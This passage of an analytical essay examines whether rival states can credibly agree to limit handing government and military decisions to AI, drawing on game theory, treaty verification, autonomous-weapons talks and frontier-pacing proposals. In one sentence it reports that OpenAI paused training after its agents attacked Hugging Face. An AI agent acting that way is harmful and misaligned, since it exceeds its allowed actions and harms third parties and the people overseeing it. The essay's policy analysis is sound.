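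Permanent retaliation is also risky, because states make mistakes. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, the agreement has a 40 per cent chance of collapsing within ten years. The states could instead answer cheating with one year of delegation and then go back to holding back. If cheating is noticed after a year, the cheat gains 1 and then loses 2 the following year, so a state loses overall by cheating if it gives next year more than half the weight it gives this year. This milder rule requires more patience than permanent retaliation, but the agreement can survive a false alarm.

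In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) says cooperation depends on the payoffs, the importance of future dealings and the number of states. The number of states matters because retaliation is hard to direct at only one of them. If one of 20 states cheats and the others respond by delegating more decisions to AI, they also punish each other.

### Why delegation is hard to observe

Satellites can photograph missile silos, and the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, allowed the United States and Russia each to make up to 18 inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they need a great deal of electricity and chips that only a few companies can make. The plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on data centres being hard to hide. A coalition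 led by the United States and China would cap the number of calculations anyone could use to train a model and check compliance by tracking AI chips.

A government can hand decisions to AI without building anything. An interior ministry that uses a model to draft visa decisions could, the next day, start letting the model send them without review. The chips and the electricity bill would stay the same, and so might the signature on each letter, if an official signed them all without reading. An inspector would need the ministry's internal records to detect the change, and staff could alter those records. An army's records would also reveal its plans. Ministers may not know how carefully their own staff check the model's work, so a government could break a promise to hold back without meaning to.

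Outsiders would have some clues. A ministry that claims to spend ten minutes reviewing each of 1,000 decisions a day needs about 21 full-time reviewers. If it employs two, they have less than a minute for each decision. Published appeal results would help too, since a ministry that loses many appeals probably isn't checking much. These clues are useful for a benefits office, which has little reason to hide its staffing from a foreign power. A rival's air-defence command would publish no such information, and its soldiers might delegate far more in a war than in any exercise an inspector could watch. If cheating by the command took five years to discover, the states would need the patience shown in the table's third row to keep an agreement, and they might discover the cheating only when the fighting started.

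### What agreements can achieve without an enforcer

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, the political scientist James Fearon (2018) models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack, with no outside authority to enforce agreements between them. Arms deter an attack, but they also give a state more influence over disputes that never lead to war. The states can agree to limit their arms, and the prospect of renewed competition can hold them to the agreement, but only up to a point.

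Rival states can't disarm completely, because deep cuts make a secret build-up more tempting. Suppose a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the two sides' arms. If each has 100 units and one secretly adds 20, its chance rises from 50 per cent to about 55. If each has cut its arms to 10, the same 20 units raise that chance to 75 per cent. With no authority above them to prevent an attack, even states that cooperate have to keep enough arms to make attacking unattractive.

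The same reasoning suggests that two rivals shouldn't try to ban all delegation in their armed forces. If neither had any automated air defence, each would gain a great deal by secretly building one. An agreement that let both use fast software against incoming missiles, while requiring people to approve attacks, would leave each less exposed to cheating. But it would also permit some of the delegation that worries people, and the line between defence and attack is hard to draw, because software that aims defensive missiles could help aim offensive ones.

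Patience can also delay an agreement. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that a long future makes a deal easier to enforce but gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms. In the game above, each state loses 2 for every year without a deal. If a state could win terms worth an extra 0.2 a year by holding out for a year, it would gain about 10 over a 50-year deal but only 1 over a five-year deal. Two patient governments might therefore spend years arguing over a treaty that both would keep.

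### Promises about how states use AI

The best-known promise between the two leading AI powers is that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to this in Lima in November 2024, according to the White House's summary of their meeting. The agreement is not a treaty and includes no means of checking compliance. It also does not cover the systems that warn a president of an attack or the software that recommends a response, though either could largely determine what the president does.

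Few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war for them, so each government would probably keep this promise even if the other didn't. The promise is therefore fairly believable without inspections, but it also probably changes little, unless one side comes to fear that its leaders would not survive long enough to give an order.

Governments have found it much harder to limit weapons that they expect to use. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as systems that select and attack targets without a person's intervention. The person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Using such a weapon is among the furthest a state can go in delegating decisions. The laws of war already apply, including the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians.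 But states have not agreed on rules specifically for these weapons.

States have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In October 2026, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries then proposed opening negotiations at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November. The conference instead gave a group of government experts two more years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

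The convention works by consensus, so a few states can stop what most want. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames years of stalemate largely on states that used this rule to block progress. Activists in Geneva accused Russia and the United States in particular of doing so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

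A treaty among willing states could avoid the veto, but it would leave out the armies that matter most to the argument from rivalry. Compliance would also be difficult to check, because the same drone could attack with or without a person's approval, and a software update could switch it between the two. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects nobody can predict. Inspectors might check the ban on targeting people by examining what a weapon's sensors are set to detect, but they would find it much harder to confirm that an operator approved each attack during a battle.

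### Proposals to slow the building of AI

Most recent proposals are about how companies build AI, with little on what governments do with it. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories wanted the American government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The statement doesn't bind anyone, including the signatories' employers.

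*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had paused training of its models because its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A company can evidently pause by itself for a while, but it is less likely to stay paused if its competitors continue, which is why the employees wanted governments involved.

In September the legislators behind three American state laws on AI safety urged the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing talks with China on AI to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. Preparing early makes sense because a government that wants a deal in an emergency won't have years to develop inspection methods.

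Dario Amodei has made more detailed proposals. In June 2026 he argued that the government should require technical testing of the most advanced models, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his essay of November 2026, outlines a law that would require outside tests, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

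Evaluators inside a company could check compliance with these rules much sooner than a foreign inspector could check a ministry. But an American law would not bind Chinese companies. If American companies waited 90 days in each of two generations and Chinese companies didn't wait, the 180 days of delay would use up most of a lead of six and a half months. The loss might be smaller, since Chinese companies learn partly from American models and would have less to learn from.

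David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Large companies can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than small ones. Yet a power to block dangerous training would mostly affect the largest companies, including Anthropic. Sacks's objection is a reason to examine who writes the tests and how small companies would fare, but it doesn't address whether the plan would reduce the danger.

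### The Paris Call and the United Nations

On 9 November 2026, six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies backed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary attended the meeting.

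The developers promised to report their models' known risks, build in ways to interrupt the models, and let qualified outsiders evaluate them. The signatories will add non-sensitive evaluation results to a public collection, and governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Whistleblowers could speed up the detection of cheating, perhaps more than formal inspections would. But the declaration is voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*) that he agreed with its contents but it would not work without regulators to follow up.

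According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, President Emmanuel Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the principles to gain access to markets. By his count, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by late November. Denying market access could work even on rivals with little patience. If losing customers reduced a rule-breaker's payoff by 2, breaking the rules alone would yield 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from keeping them. The penalty would be strongest if the whole European Union adopted it. It would have the least effect on armies, which sell nothing, and on Chinese companies that sell mainly at home.

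Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports that on 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight. He made the request at a summit in Barbados, where he warned of a race to the bottom on safety standards. So far the proposal has no signatories. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he wanted AI to be safe wherever people develop or use it, so a framework could in principle cover governments' own decisions. He leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will have to persuade the states that declined to sign in Paris.

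A government could support all these plans for AI companies and still let software refuse benefits without review. The proposal for a treaty on superintelligence would deliberately preserve access to today's AI, which is already far better than the programs Michigan and Texas used. Limits on building new AI would mainly prevent states from delegating to systems that don't exist yet. They could do a lot to address the fear of one dominant system, but would do little about delegation in ordinary ministries.

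### Courts, constitutions and voters

States also hold back because of their own laws, even when no rival has promised to do the same. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, though national law can allow exceptions with safeguards. German law lets a government office issue a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the decision involves no discretion. A computer may therefore calculate a tax bill, but an official has to decide whether a family's hardship justifies an exception.

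The word "solely" leaves a gap, since an office can employ somebody to approve whatever the system recommends. The European Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 by ruling that a company's automated credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Courts have also stopped whole systems. In 2020 a court in The Hague halted SyRI, which combined Dutch government records to look for likely welfare fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to private life. The rulings against Arkansas and Idaho had a similar effect on systems used in home care.

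Voters are a slower check. Most people never deal with the systems that harm others, and the Dutch prime minister who resigned over the childcare scandal returned after the next election. Undemocratic states can also restrain their own use of AI. In 2022 China's Supreme People's Court told judges that AI may assist them but must not decide cases in their place, however advanced it becomes. A ruling party may want an identifiable judge to answer for a decision as much as voters do.

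Domestic limits have an advantage over treaties because they are often public. A foreign government can read the German statute and learn of a court ruling on the day it appears. This could make a promise of restraint easier to trust when it comes from a state with open courts than from one where nobody can sue. But a less careful rival could also learn exactly which uses of AI the other side won't match.

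Rivalry does seem to put pressure on these limits. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome, and justified it partly by citing a race with America's adversaries. It singled out a Colorado law on discrimination by AI in decisions, including those about jobs, loans and essential government services. In Europe, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay rules on high-risk uses of AI by up to 16 months, as part of a drive to make European companies more competitive. That motive is economic, and companies that dislike regulation would have lobbied for delay even without a foreign rival.

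Governments haven't simply abandoned their limits, though. Illinois adopted an AI safety law after Trump's order, joining California and New York. These laws cover how companies build AI, so they are only indirect evidence about delegation by governments. A bigger weakness is that many limits never applied where rivalry is strongest. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Courts have much less say over a Danish air-defence system than over an automated refusal of benefits to a Danish claimant.

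### Whether restraint rewards the least careful state

The main objection is that careful states will obey the limits while careless ones ignore them. The careful state then gets the worst payoff in the game, and its rival sets the terms for everybody. Anthropic makes a version of this case in an essay on American and Chinese AI in 2028. It argues that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI because the leaders can shape the rules for using it. It adds that democracies currently have much more computing power and should avoid making it easier for China's Communist Party to catch up. Anthropic would profit from some of the policies it recommends, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

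One can accept this and still favour caution. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead lets the leader take more precautions without losing, so a government might protect its lead to have time for checks. This is probably how Amodei can support both export controls and slower development. But the same controls give China a reason to think that any joint limit would keep it in second place.

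How much a state risks by trying restraint depends on what it loses while its rival cheats. Suppose a state could hold back for ten years instead of racing. If the rival also holds back, the state gains 2 a year, or 20 in all, counting all years equally. If the rival cheats and the state notices after one year, it loses 1 and can then delegate too. Restraint is then worth trying unless the chance of cheating is above 95 per cent. If the state takes five years to notice, it loses 5, and the threshold falls to 80 per cent. If cheating gave the rival a decisive lead and the state lost 100, restraint would be worth trying only if the chance of cheating was below about 17 per cent.

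For benefits, permits and most other civil work, any loss is closer to 1, and a country can reverse its decision later. Chatham House adds that open institutions and the rule of law may themselves help a country use AI well. If so, some restraint would strengthen the state. The objection is much stronger for cyber defence or advanced AI research, where noticing a year late could harm a state, and it might not recover.

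States that compete in one area can still agree to hold back in another. Scott notes in *Beyond the Space Race* that the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union also helped to produce the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Both countries were still trying to reach the Moon when they agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. They could do so partly because their missiles on land and in submarines already met their needs. Governments may likewise find it easier to give up kinds of delegation they have little need for, such as letting AI order a nuclear attack, than those their generals have come to depend on.
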